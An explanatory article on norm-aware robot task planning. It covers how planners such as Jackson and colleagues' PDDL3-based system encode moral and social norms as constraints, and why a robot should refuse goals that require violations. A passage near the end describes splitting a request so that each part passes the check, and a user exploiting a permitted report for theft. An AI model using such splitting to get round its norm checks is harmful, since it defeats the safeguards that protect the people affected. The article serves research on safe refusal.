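# Norm-aware task planning: how a robot can refuse a goal that would require breaking a moral or social norm

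## How a robot plans a task, and what a norm is

In norm-aware task planning, a robot checks its whole plan against moral and social rules before it starts to act. The approach combines automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions, with the study of norms in philosophy and psychology. It is needed when a person asks for an acceptable result that the robot can achieve only by doing something objectionable.

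*An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Jackson, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A wheeled robot with sensors but no arms moves between a corridor, a laboratory, a study room and a washroom in a university building. In each place, a person tells it to "report occupants". To report who is in a room, the robot must first take a picture of the room, and to take a picture, it must first make a noise to get people's attention. Making a noise requires no earlier step, so the robot's plan is to make a noise, take a picture and then report. In the washroom, a privacy norm forbids taking pictures.

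Of the noise, the picture and the report, only the picture breaks a rule. A robot that checks only its next action will therefore make the noise, draw the attention of everyone in the washroom, and then find that it cannot take the picture. A robot that plans all three steps before acting can decline the task before making the noise.

### States, actions and plans

Task planning determines which actions a robot should take and in what order. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, uses the example of a kitchen that contains a robot, a pizza and a book. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In this kitchen, it records where the robot is, where the pizza and the book are, what the robot is holding, and whether the pizza is cooked. These five variables have 4, 5, 5, 3 and 2 possible values respectively,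 which gives 600 possible states. The number of states grows exponentially as variables are added, so planners generate states as needed instead of listing them all in advance. Many planners describe a state with predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of particular objects, such as "the robot is in the washroom".

An action has a precondition, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and an effect, which the action makes true. To pick up the pizza, the robot must be where the pizza is, with an empty gripper. Afterwards, it is holding the pizza. Anything not included in the effect stays as it was. A goal is a condition on the final state. In this example, the goal is that the pizza is cooked and on the plate. It does not specify where the book should be, so the book may end up anywhere.

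A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₖ that leads from the initial state s₀ through states s₁, …, sₖ. Each state sᵢ₋₁ must satisfy the precondition of aᵢ, taking aᵢ in that state must produce sᵢ, and the final state sₖ must satisfy the goal. The plan for the pizza has eight actions: go to the box, pick up the pizza, carry it to the oven, put it down, cook it, pick it up again, carry it to the plate, and put it down.

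The washroom command has the same structure, with a shorter chain:

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Status in the washroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a noise | none | the robot has made a noise | no norm against it |
| Take a picture | the robot has made a noise | the robot has taken a picture | forbidden |
| Report occupants | the robot has taken a picture | the robot has reported the occupants | no norm against it |

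Reading the table from the bottom up shows why the robot can't achieve the goal without violating the norm. Only the report achieves the goal, and only a picture makes the report possible. If the robot had another way to count people, such as listening at the door, it could avoid the violation. Whether a goal requires a violation therefore depends on all the actions available to the robot, as well as on the goal and the norm.

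Motion planning, which is separate from task planning, works out how the robot's body gets from one place to another. It looks for a continuous path through the robot's possible positions that avoids collisions. The two interact because geometry can force a change in the task plan. Garrett and colleagues describe a robot that has to put a pot on a burner. The task plan "pick up the pot, put it on the burner" works unless a kettle is in the way, in which case the robot needs a different plan that moves the kettle first. Norms can also apply to motion, such as how close a robot may pass to a person. Jackson and colleagues' planner decides whether to take a picture, and they leave norms about motion to future work.

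Task planning suits a robot that may have to refuse a goal, because a task planner has a finite set of states and actions and can in principle establish that no sequence of actions reaches the goal. The most widely used motion planners cannot recognise when a problem has no solution. The task planner's advantage depends on simplifying assumptions that are not guaranteed in a real building. Garrett and colleagues confine their survey to problems in which every action has exactly its listed effect and the robot knows the state of the world completely.

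### The language of the planner

A planner needs all this in machine-readable form. The usual choice is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which a committee of researchers drew up for a planning competition in 1998 so that rival planners could attempt the same problems. In *PDDL*, the manual for that first version, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) intended the language to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning what can be true there, what actions are possible and what those actions do. They deliberately left out advice about which action to choose.

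A PDDL description has two parts. The domain description lists the predicates and actions, and it stays the same from task to task. The problem description lists the objects, the facts true at the start, and the goal. In the manual's example, the domain has three actions (move a briefcase, put something in, take something out), and moving the briefcase moves everything inside it. In the problem, the briefcase starts at home with a paycheck inside, and a dictionary is also at home. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck still at home. A planner has to work out that the paycheck must come out before the briefcase leaves, although this step is not part of the goal.

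The robot of Jackson and colleagues has the same set of actions in the corridor and the washroom. Only one initial fact differs, with a place-recognition component supplying "in(washroom)" instead of "in(corridor)". This change alone doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a practical guide to the language, warns that predicates have no intrinsic meaning and acquire it only through the initial facts and the actions that change them. The word "washroom" therefore implies nothing about privacy, and someone has to write the norm down. The guide also notes that any fact missing from the initial list counts as false, so if the robot fails to register that it is in a washroom, the planner will assume it is elsewhere and approve the picture.

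The 1998 manual already included something similar to a norm. A domain could declare "safety constraints", such as a ban on deleting files that have no backup on tape. But a plan only had to satisfy these constraints at its end, so it could break one along the way if it undid the breach before finishing. A robot could therefore take a picture in the washroom and report from the corridor, and the plan would pass because the robot was no longer taking pictures in a washroom when it ended. The norm has to hold at every step, and Jackson and colleagues chose PDDL3, a later version of the language, because it can express such conditions.

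### What a norm is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as the rules of a group that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. These rules don't have to be written down. They cover theft and broken promises, and also how close to stand to someone in conversation. Their dependence on the situation matters a good deal for robots. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, shouting is acceptable on a beach but not in a library.

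Jackson and colleagues put this into a formula. A norm has the form

C ⟹ op(x)

where C is a context, the circumstances that switch the norm on; op is an operator, one of "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligated"; and x is the content, a set of actions or states. For the washroom, C is being in the washroom, the operator is "forbidden", and the content is taking a picture.

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had divided norms into nearly the same three parts in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*. He called them character, content and condition of application, and together the norm-kernel. He also separated categorical norms from hypothetical ones. A categorical norm applies whenever there is an opportunity to do the thing, as with an order to shut the window. A hypothetical norm adds a further condition, as with an order to shut the window if it starts raining.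 The ban on pictures in the washroom is hypothetical because it depends on being in a washroom, which is not implied by the act of taking a picture. The robot architecture that Jackson and colleagues extended had previously handled only categorical bans, so it could forbid pictures everywhere or not at all.

Von Wright held that "must not" and "ought" can each be defined in terms of the other, since a ban on an act is a duty to refrain from it. He left open whether "may" simply means the absence of a ban. The planner can work to some extent without an answer, because a permission alone rules out no plan.

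Von Wright lists more components than the formula includes. A prescription, meaning a norm that someone issues for someone else, also has an authority who issues it, a subject to whom it applies and an occasion on which it applies. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) restores the subject by attaching norms to roles. In its running example, football, a goalkeeper must defend the goal and a referee must not play. The paper states the norms abstractly and then connects them to a particular setting, so the same rules serve children who use two trees as goalposts and robots on a marked pitch. Neither scheme includes the authority. A robot that has only the formula can work out that a norm forbids the picture, but it has no record of who could lift the ban.

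### Moral norms, social norms, safety rules and preferences

Moral norms differ from social conventions largely in who, if anyone, can lift them. Suppose someone tells a household robot to pay for a delivery with cash from the lodger's drawer. The norm against this is moral, and the head of the household cannot cancel it by allowing the act. The psychologist Elliot Turiel based a test on this distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes in detail. The experimenter asks whether an act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in other places and at other times. By their fourth birthday, most children judge that hitting another child would still be wrong if the rule against it were lifted, but that wearing pajamas to school would not.

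In *Diagnosing Norms*, Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and think it proper, whereas a person may keep a moral injunction whatever everyone else does. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) includes among its household rules that a robot serving food should not use decorative items. This rule would not apply in a house where the whole family eats off the decorative plates.

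Safety rules are based on the risk of injury. For example, a robot passing someone a knife should offer the handle. A user preference belongs to one person, who can change it without giving a reason. A resident who wants the vacuuming done before noon today may choose another time tomorrow.

Most cases a robot meets will be less clear-cut than these examples, and even the knife example combines a safety rule with a social norm. Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* that a kitchen assistant should also not come up behind the chef with a knife without warning, which would be alarming even if nobody got hurt. Preferences become more like norms when enough people share them. *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot planning system, treats both codified rules, such as stopping at red lights, and the preferences of a population, such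 as keeping one's distance from pedestrians, as norms that a robot must satisfy. Bicchieri adds that customs turn into social norms over time, and social norms back into customs.

The border between morality and manners is the most disputed. Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits into his water glass before drinking from it. Many thought this wrong even if the host had said anyone could do it, which is the response Turiel expected for moral matters. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of participants said the act had affected the other guests badly, so the judgment may have been about harm. But later studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues used acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and found that people gave the moral pattern of answers to many acts they called harmless. A cleaning robot could plausibly face the flag case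 if a flag were the nearest cloth.

People also differ over what an agreed rule implies. *Where Norms and References Collide* asked participants to decide which object an instruction referred to. Their agreement was modest but consistent when the rule was to clean dirty items or to cook with clean tools, and weaker when the rule was to clean up hazards first.

The formula C ⟹ op(x) does not express these distinctions, and a planner that treats every norm as binding does not need them. They matter when somebody asks the robot to make an exception. The resident can waive her own preference about the vacuuming, but the person who gave the washroom command cannot waive the privacy of whoever is inside.

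### A plan, or a reason why there is none

A norm-aware planner should return a plan that reaches the goal and keeps every norm if one exists, and refuse the goal if reaching it would require breaking a norm. A planner that looks only for the goal may well break a norm even when an acceptable plan is available. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three planners built on large AI models in 550 simulated everyday scenes. In every scene, both an acceptable and an unacceptable sequence of actions reached the goal, and the instruction did not mention the norm. The planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%.

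No acceptable sequence exists in the washroom, so the planner should explain why. Jackson and colleagues' planner returned the three-step plan for the corridor, the laboratory and the study room. For the washroom, it returned an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that contradict one another, showing that taking a picture was incompatible with being there. The test was modest, with one norm, one command and previously recorded sensor data, and the robot carried out none of the plans. Turning the core into a spoken refusal remained future work.

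The explanation matters because planning can fail for ordinary reasons. If the robot's camera were broken, "report occupants" would have no plan in any room, and a planner that returned only "no plan found" would give the same reply as it does in the washroom. The person who gave the order needs to know the cause, because a new camera would fix only the first problem.

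## Forbidden actions, forbidden plans, and goals that require a violation

A robot can refuse some commands without planning. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) listed five conditions that a command should meet before a robot accepts it, and they programmed a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to refuse commands that fail any of them. Their method tests the command and the action that would carry it out, which is enough for "walk forward" but not for "report occupants" in the washroom.

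### Checking the command and the next action

The five conditions are that the robot knows how to do what the person wants, is physically able to do it, can do it now given its other goals, is obliged by its social role to do it, and would break no normative principle by doing it. Earlier robots mostly refused because they lacked the knowledge or ability. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes what can go wrong when a robot checks only these two conditions. One robot follows a stranger in the street who says "Please follow me." Another tears a board off the neighbour's fence when a contractor asks for one more plank for the floor.

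Briggs and Scheutz wrote logical rules for obligation and permissibility. The central rule is

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

where α is the robot and φ is what the person wants to bring about. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to achieve φ and has no permission to leave φ undone. Obligations come from roles. A supervisor's wish creates one, unless the goal is reserved for administrators, in which case only an administrator's wish will do. Permission to leave φ undone comes from danger: if φ could harm any agent, including the robot, every agent may decline it.

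The rules cancel the robot's duty to perform the dangerous act but don't forbid the act itself. This is still enough to stop the robot, because in this scheme a person's wish becomes a goal only if the robot has a duty to fulfill it.

In the demonstration, the Nao sits and stands on command, and then a person tells it to walk forward when it is at the edge of a surface. The robot has no information about the edge, so its rules give it no grounds to refuse. It adopts the goal and starts its walking routine, which switches on the sonar. The sonar detects no support ahead, the routine fails, and the robot says it can't walk forward because there is no support ahead. It also stores that fact. When the person repeats the order, the robot can infer from its rules that walking forward could cause harm and is therefore unsafe, which allows it to decline. It answers, "But, it is unsafe." The person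 says, "I will catch you." The robot says "Okay" and walks forward at the next order.

The reversal is possible because the rule about edges has an exception clause that lets new information cancel the danger. The published rules don't include a test of whether the person can catch the robot. Briggs and Scheutz present the exchange as a proof of concept, along with a similar one about obstacles in which the robot also refuses someone who lacks the authority to give the order. They hand-coded the selection of an explanation for each case.

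Walking forward one metre is a single action, so checking the command is much the same as checking the action. The two checks differ when a task has several steps.

### DIARC and the washroom

The Nao ran on DIARC ("Distributed, Integrated, Affect, Reflection, Cognition"), an architecture that Matthias Scheutz and colleagues developed to connect a robot's abilities in software. DIARC has separate components for tasks such as recognising speech, working out what a sentence refers to, seeing and moving, and each component lists the actions it can provide. Components can join or leave while the robot is running, so its available actions can change. A central goal manager receives goals from conversations or from the robot's own processes, ranks them, and chooses actions. Jackson and colleagues, who used the same architecture, describe this choice as "just-in-time" because the manager mostly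 takes whichever basic action will serve a goal immediately.

Before the goal manager had a planner, its moral check was a simple list of forbidden actions and forbidden states. It never took an action on the list, or one that it knew would directly cause a state on the list. The check did not rule out actions that would lead to a forbidden state indirectly.

Even a context-sensitive list, which banned taking pictures only in washrooms, would let the robot start on "report occupants". Neither the goal nor making noise is on the list, and the noise does not directly cause anything that is. The robot would stop only when it reached the step of taking a picture. By then it would have broken no norm, but it would have disturbed anyone inside without achieving its goal.

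A longer list of forbidden actions would not solve the problem. If the list banned noises in washrooms, the robot would stay silent even when it ought to warn people about a fire. The noise is objectionable here because it serves a task that the robot will not finish. That depends on the goal and the later steps, which a list of actions does not include. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) make the related point that planners in general make a huge number of decisions about which actions to include, and that it does not necessarily make sense to judge the ethics of each one.

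### Simulating what happens next

Some robots predict the consequences of an action before taking it. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a Nao robot with an "Ethical Layer", a separate program that simulates each move the robot might make next and compares the results. Because the simulation includes people as well as the robot, it can detect harm that nobody listed in advance.

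They tested it in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, with a second, slower Nao standing in for a human. Two small tables marked possible destinations, one of which they designated as dangerous. About once a second, the robot used the direction of the "human's" gaze to infer which table the "human" was heading for. If the "human" was moving, the robot considered up to five moves: going to either table, or to one of three points along the "human's" expected path. For each move, the layer extended both robots' paths in straight lines, assumed they would stop if they came within half a metre of each other, and calculated how far each would end up from the dangerous table.

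The scoring put the human's safety first. If a move left the human insufficiently safe, the move's score was the human's safety level. Otherwise, the score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether it was following an order. With this one program, the robot avoided the dangerous table when it had no orders and went there when the human told it to. When the human walked towards the danger, the robot cut across the human's path, even if it had an order to go to the other table. Once the human stopped, the robot went back to carrying out the order.

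This falls between checking an action and checking a plan. The layer accounts for the effects of a move and the likely movements of other people, but not for the rest of the robot's task. In the washroom, it would simulate the noise, predict that people will look up, find no harm and allow the action.

Vanderelst and Winfield say the design could be extended to evaluate goals. Because the simulation can include a model of the robot's own controller, it could in principle work out which actions a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221, would lead to. A simulation of all of "report occupants" would reach the picture before the robot had made any noise, but it would show only that one sequence of actions breaks a norm. Before deciding whether to refuse, the robot also needs to know whether another sequence would achieve the goal without breaking one.

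### Four situations

How a robot should handle a forbidden step depends on its alternatives. Let P be the set of all plans that lead from the current state to the goal, including those that break norms. Let Q be the set of all courses of action available to the robot, which includes the plans in P, courses of action that don't reach the goal, and stopping. Stopping is included because a robot can break an obligation by doing nothing. Let V(x) mean that x breaks a norm at some step.

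| Situation | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable violation | V(p) for the plan p that the robot has found, but ¬V(p′) for some other p′ in P | replan |
| Goal that requires a violation | P is not empty, V(p) for every p in P, and ¬V(q) for some q in Q | refuse |
| Dilemma | V(q) for every q in Q | choose the least bad course |
| No plan | P is empty, and ¬V(q) for some q in Q | report inability |

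Except in the easy case, where the robot's plan breaks no norm, exactly one of these four cases applies.

Taking the contractor's plank from the fence is an avoidable violation if there is a stack of boards in the van. The robot should discard that plan and fetch a board from the van. Refusing would be a mistake, since the contractor asked for something acceptable. All the scenes in the test by Zhao and colleagues were of this kind.

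The goal "report occupants" requires a violation when the room is a washroom. The camera works, so a plan exists, but every plan includes taking a picture in the washroom. The robot can keep all its norms by not doing the task, so it should refuse.

Refusing to act does not help a robot when staying still would also break a norm. Suppose a robot is standing in front of a fire exit, which it must not block, and someone has parked a bed behind it, so that the only way out is through a treatment room it must not enter. The robot will break a norm whether it stays or moves. To choose the less serious breach, it needs a ranking of norms, which the formula C ⟹ op(x) does not supply. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) describes an action system for such cases that consults a separate ethical reasoner. The system also records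 what the robot did and any resulting states that may have violated norms, so that the robot can justify itself afterwards.

When a person asks a robot without arms to bring a cup, no plan exists because the robot can't carry things. It should just report that, since the reason isn't a moral one. The condition "P is not empty" in the definition of a goal that requires a violation excludes this case. In logic, any statement about every member of an empty set is true, so "every plan breaks a norm" is true of the cup goal as well as the washroom goal. If the program tested only that statement, the robot would tell the person that bringing a cup was wrong.

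These situations only partly match Briggs and Scheutz's five conditions. If the robot lacks the knowledge or ability to achieve a goal, there is no plan, or none that it can find. If the permissibility condition fails, the goal itself may require a violation, or only the first plan the robot found may require one. Social role is a separate reason to refuse. A robot asked to follow a stranger may have a permissible plan for doing so but no obligation to adopt the goal.

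An action-level check cannot tell these situations apart. When it blocks the picture, it shows only that the action is forbidden at that moment. The violation may be avoidable, the goal may require it, or the robot may face a dilemma. Relying on this check can even create a dilemma, because the robot may accept a goal that requires a violation. Suppose the robot is under a norm to finish what it has agreed to do. If it says "Okay" to the washroom command and makes the noise, then stopping breaks its word and continuing invades people's privacy. It could have kept both norms by declining the command.

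### The argument for refusing at the request

A robot given a goal that requires violating a norm could refuse when it hears the request or when it reaches the forbidden step. Either way, it keeps the norm.

1. When the request arrives, the robot can establish that every plan for the goal breaks a norm.
2. The robot will not break the norm.
3. So it will not reach the goal, whatever it starts.
4. The steps before the forbidden one are worth taking only as a means to the goal.
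5. Those steps cost something.
6. So the robot should refuse before it takes any of them.

The third line follows from the first two, and the conclusion follows from the third, fourth and fifth. All the premises hold in the washroom. The planner can establish the first premise from its list of actions, and nobody wants the noise for its own sake.

Besides the disturbance, the fifth premise covers the effect on the person, who waits for a result and makes no other arrangements while the robot is busy with a task it can't finish. She may also misjudge the robot. Briggs and colleagues advise caution about robots that appear to accept an improper request and then never perform it, because people misunderstand such a robot and may lose trust in it when they find out. They mean a deliberate strategy, but a robot with only an action-level check would do the same thing by accident.

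Briggs and colleagues illustrate the value of an early answer by rewriting *Runaround*, Isaac Asimov's 1942 story in which two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to collect selenium. In one version, Speedy calls back a few hours later to report caustic vapours at the site. In another, it pauses for a few seconds after receiving the order, then says it expects to be unable to carry it out because the geological charts show volcanic activity there. The engineer names some other places with selenium, and Speedy sets off. The dialogue is invented and concerns damage to the robot rather than a moral norm, but it shows how an early answer can save the engineer hours.

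Some experimental evidence suggests that people do use an early refusal in this way. Briggs and Scheutz had people tell a Nao robot to knock down towers of coloured soda cans, including one tower it appeared to have just built. The robot protested when told to knock down that tower, and nearly all those who still had other towers left sent it to one of those instead. A human operator was controlling the robot, so the experiment is evidence about how people react to a refusal, not about any method of deciding when to refuse.

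To refuse a goal early, the robot must plan the whole task before it acts. The delay is trivial for a three-step task but may not be for a long one. If the robot runs out of planning time before finding a permissible plan, it has not shown that none exists.

### What a robot could do and what it will do

In the second premise, the robot predicts its own conduct. Philosophers disagree about whether such predictions affect what an agent ought to do, and their standard example is Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original example to Holly Smith in 1978. In its version, a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and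 receive a second-rate offer. If she agrees and writes nothing, the student will get no offer. The professor could write the comments, but if she agrees to, she won't do it.

Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she could do. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because what would happen if she agreed is worse than if she declined. *Actualism and possibilism* (Zimmerman, 2010) discusses a similar case about a book review, where the practical reason for declining is that someone else can then be asked.

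Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, defend a form of actualism in which what someone ought to do depends on the options under consideration. If the options are to agree or to decline, the professor ought to decline. If they are whole courses of action, she ought to agree and then write. These verdicts seem contradictory because she can't do both. They reply that she can still avoid doing anything wrong. If she did agree and write, it would no longer be true that she would fail to write after agreeing, so she would have had no duty to decline.

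Like the professor, the washroom robot is able to do something that it won't do. Its camera works, but its norms keep it from taking the picture. A robot that starts with the noise acts on what it could do, because the noise belongs to a sequence it is physically able to complete. A robot that declines looks like an actualist, because it acts on what it will do.

A possibilist would decline too. The professor is at fault for not writing, but the robot is right not to take the picture. If the privacy norm is sound, the robot's best course doesn't include taking the picture, so that course gives it no reason to make the noise. Refusing a goal that requires a violation therefore doesn't depend on settling the philosophical dispute.

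The dispute does matter when the robot would later fail because of a defect. The encyclopedia notes that an agent may fail to do what it could through ignorance or lack of dexterity as well as bad character. Suppose a chef asks a kitchen robot to watch a pot until she returns. The robot could stay, but its charging routine will send it away after ten minutes. Staying is a permissible plan, and a planner with no model of the charging routine will approve it. On the actualist view, the robot should decline so that the chef can ask someone else.

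Possibilists object that this excuses agents too easily, since the professor escapes a duty just by being unreliable. For a robot, the remedy is for its engineers to change the charging routine, but until they do, the chef needs an accurate forecast. Possibilists can accept this too, because many of them say the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and write, and a conditional duty to decline if she won't write.

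Acting on predictions about oneself can also go badly wrong. The encyclopedia describes a murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills one now. He could kill nobody, yet actualism implies that he ought to kill the one. A robot could make the same mistake if its planner treated the robot's own future violations as fixed facts and chose a smaller violation now to prevent a larger one later. A planner that requires every step to comply with the norms avoids this mistake because it never assumes that the robot will commit a violation. It can safely rely on the prediction that the robot will comply, which is the only prediction the second premise requires.

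### When the world may change

The argument for refusing a request as soon as it is made holds only if what is forbidden now will still be forbidden when the robot acts. Suppose someone asks a robot at three o'clock to photograph a seminar room for a maintenance report due at five, and a norm forbids photographing people without their consent. The room is full, so every plan that starts immediately breaks the norm, but the room may be empty by five.

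If the robot has the timetable, the violation is avoidable because the robot can plan to wait until the seminar ends. Without the timetable, it has only a probability that the room will be free, and the decision depends on the early steps. The robot loses little by driving to the corridor outside the room, and it can check again at the door. If the task began with asking everyone to clear their desks, the robot would do better to find out first whether the room will be free. The debate about Professor Procrastinate usually assumes that there is a fact about what an agent would do in any circumstances. The later paper *Probabilism* instead offers a solution for an open future, which is closer to the robot's position.

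An early refusal also gives the person a chance to provide information the robot lacks. Someone did this for the Nao by saying "I will catch you", and could do it here by saying "they all leave at four". If the robot sets off in silence and refuses only at the door, there may be nobody around to provide that information.

A permissible plan can also become forbidden while the robot is carrying it out, for example because someone walks into the room that the robot is about to photograph. Or the robot may lack a relevant fact at the start. The Nao had no information about the edge until its routine switched on the sonar, so it would have approved the walk if it had checked the whole plan when it received the request. A robot therefore needs plan-level checking to decide whether to start and action-level checking to decide whether to continue.

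### When the early steps are useful

The fourth premise fails for some tasks. Suppose a person tells a robot to clean the study room and then photograph the private letters on the desk. Only the photographs are forbidden, and the cleaning is useful without them, so the robot has no good reason to refuse the whole request.

The robot should refuse the photographs and offer to do the cleaning. It should make the offer before it starts, because the person may not want half of the task, which can be worse than none of it. If she tells it to empty a cupboard and move the contents to a room that it must not enter, doing only the permitted half leaves everything on the floor. As with the professor, agreeing and not delivering is worse than declining. To choose between offering part of a task and refusing all of it, the robot needs to compare the state in which it would have to stop with the state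 if it never starts, and a list of norms doesn't contain that comparison.

### When the purpose lies outside the plan

A planner checks plans only for the goal it receives, but the person may have a further goal in mind. The simplest way to get around the check is to split the request. If someone in the washroom asks only for a noise, the goal is permissible and the robot makes the noise. If she then asks for a picture, the robot refuses. It has kept the privacy norm but disturbed the room for nothing, as it would have with an action-level check.

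The more serious problem is that the person making the request may be the one who commits the forbidden act. For example, she may ask the robot to report who is in the study room because she intends to steal a laptop when nobody is there. Every step of the robot's plan passes the check because the theft is not one of those steps. A request can therefore pass and still lead to harm, although the argument for early refusal still holds for the goals the planner rejects.

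A planner could include the person's likely actions after the robot has finished. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot does something similar when it predicts where the human will walk, but it considers only two destinations and assumes a straight line. Predicting a theft from a request for an occupancy report is far harder. Almost anyone could use such a report to steal something, so a robot that refused whenever theft was possible would refuse almost every request for one. The robot needs evidence about what this person will do, which is more likely to come from what she has said than from the plan.

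Briggs and Scheutz's condition about social role helps a little, because the robot can apply it without guessing anyone's intentions. The robot can refuse a stranger's request for an occupancy report because, unlike a building manager's request, it creates no obligation. The condition does not prevent a dishonest building manager from getting the report.

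## Writing norms as constraints on every step of a plan

A robot can refuse "report occupants" before it makes a sound only if it applies the privacy norm to a step it has not yet taken. Jackson and colleagues do this by rewriting each norm as a condition on every step of a plan. They then use a planner that returns only plans that meet all the conditions.

### From a norm to a constraint

Let k number the steps of a plan, and let C⟨k⟩ and x⟨k⟩ mean that the context C and the content x hold at step k. A norm that forbids x in context C becomes

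∀k, ¬(C⟨k⟩ ∧ x⟨k⟩)

which means that at no step do C and x both hold. A norm that makes x obligatory in C becomes

∀k, ¬(C⟨k⟩ ∧ ¬x⟨k⟩)

which means that at no step does C hold without x. The formulas differ only in the negation in front of the last x, as one would expect if a ban on an act is a duty to refrain from it. Jackson and colleagues list permission among their operators but give no formula for it.

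The context also has a step number, so the norm can apply at some steps of a plan and not at others. If the robot starts in the corridor and passes through the washroom, the ban on pictures applies only to the steps in the washroom.

In PDDL3, the washroom norm is a single line:

```
(and (always (or (not (did-takepicture)) (not (in washroom)))))
```

The constraint requires that, at every point in the plan, the robot either has not taken a picture or is not in the washroom. This is equivalent to the formula for a ban, because two statements are never true together exactly when at least one is false at every point. The constraint belongs in the problem description, next to the initial facts and the goal, so an operator can change the norms without editing the actions.

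The fact "did-takepicture" comes from a convention in the robot's software. Every action automatically has the effect that the robot has done it, so "grasp(x)" makes "did-grasp(x)" true as well as any effects a programmer has listed, such as "holding(x)". This is useful because PDDL3 constraints apply to states, whereas taking a picture is an action. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, show that conditions on states cannot always capture conditions on actions. Suppose a robot could count the people in a room by photographing them or by listening at the door, and the only listed effect of either action was that the robot knows the number. Both plans would pass through identical states, so no condition on states could ban the camera and allow the listening. The "did" facts make the states differ. Bonassi and colleagues regard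 this kind of remodelling as a burden because someone must normally add the facts and revise the actions by hand, but here the software does it.

*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) defines "always" over the states s₀, …, sₙ that a plan passes through. The condition must hold in every state, including the initial state s₀. The safety constraints of 1998 applied only to the last state.

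*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) distinguishes strong constraints, which a plan must satisfy, from soft constraints, which a plan may break with some loss of quality. The washroom norm is a strong constraint. If it were soft, the planner could return the usual three steps in the washroom with a worse score, and the robot would have no grounds for refusing.

### Planning by constraint solving

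The washroom planner turns the question "is there a plan of h steps?" into one large logical formula and passes it to a general-purpose solver, whereas many planners search through the states they can reach from the initial state. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed this approach, known as planning as satisfiability, in 1992. Jackson and colleagues added the norms to an existing planner from *An Incremental Constraint-Based Framework for Task and Motion Planning* (Dantam, Kingston and colleagues, 2018).

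The formula has a separate true-or-false variable for each fact in each state and for each action at each step. "The robot makes a noise at step 0" is one variable, and "the robot makes a noise at step 1" is another. The planner then adds constraints that make the variables behave like a plan:

- The initial facts hold in state 0, and the goal holds in state h.
- If the robot takes an action at step k, the action's preconditions hold in state k and its effects hold in state k+1.
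- A fact keeps its value from one state to the next unless the robot takes an action that changes it.
- The robot takes at most one action at a time.

The solver needs an explicit rule that facts keep their values, which planning researchers call a frame axiom, even if the rule seems obvious. Without it, the solver could reach the goal by making "did-takepicture" true in state 2 although the robot had never used its camera.

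The solver looks for an assignment, a choice of true or false for every variable, that satisfies all the constraints. If it finds one, the true action variables, in order, form the plan. Dantam and colleagues use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which can also handle constraints from other areas of mathematics, such as linear arithmetic. That would help with a norm about battery charge or distance, but the washroom problem needs only true and false variables.

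The planner first looks for a one-step plan and adds a step each time the formula has no solution. Dantam and colleagues make this efficient by keeping the constraints in a stack with the goal on top. To lengthen the plan, the planner removes the goal, adds the rules for one more step and puts the goal back, now applied to the new final step. The solver keeps the other constraints. An unsatisfiable formula usually means only that the plan must be longer, so the planner needs further evidence to declare a goal infeasible.

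Dantam and colleagues designed the stack for robot arms. When their motion planner can't find a path for one of the actions, the task planner adds a constraint that rules out the plan it has just produced, and the solver searches for another. The task planner can accept norms as extra constraints in the same way. Any assignment the solver returns then satisfies the norms along with the other constraints, so the planner cannot return a plan that breaks a norm as written.

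### The washroom command over three steps

The command is small enough to work through by hand. Four facts are enough if we ignore the other rooms: N (the robot has made a noise), T (it has taken a picture), R (it has reported the occupants) and W (it is in the washroom). A subscript gives the state or step. For every step k, the three actions add

noiseₖ ⇒ Nₖ₊₁

pictureₖ ⇒ Nₖ ∧ Tₖ₊₁

reportₖ ⇒ Tₖ ∧ Rₖ₊₁

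and for every state k, the norm adds

¬(Wₖ ∧ Tₖ)

A three-step plan has four states, which gives 16 variables for facts and 9 for actions. These 25 variables have about 33.5 million possible assignments.

In the corridor, N₀, T₀, R₀ and W₀ are all false, and the goal is R₃. The robot has not reported anything at the start, so it must do so at some step, and before that it needs a picture, and before the picture a noise. Three actions in that order, one at a time, fill all three steps. The robot must therefore make a noise at step 0, take the picture at step 1 and report at step 2. The frame axioms settle the remaining facts:

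| Fact | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
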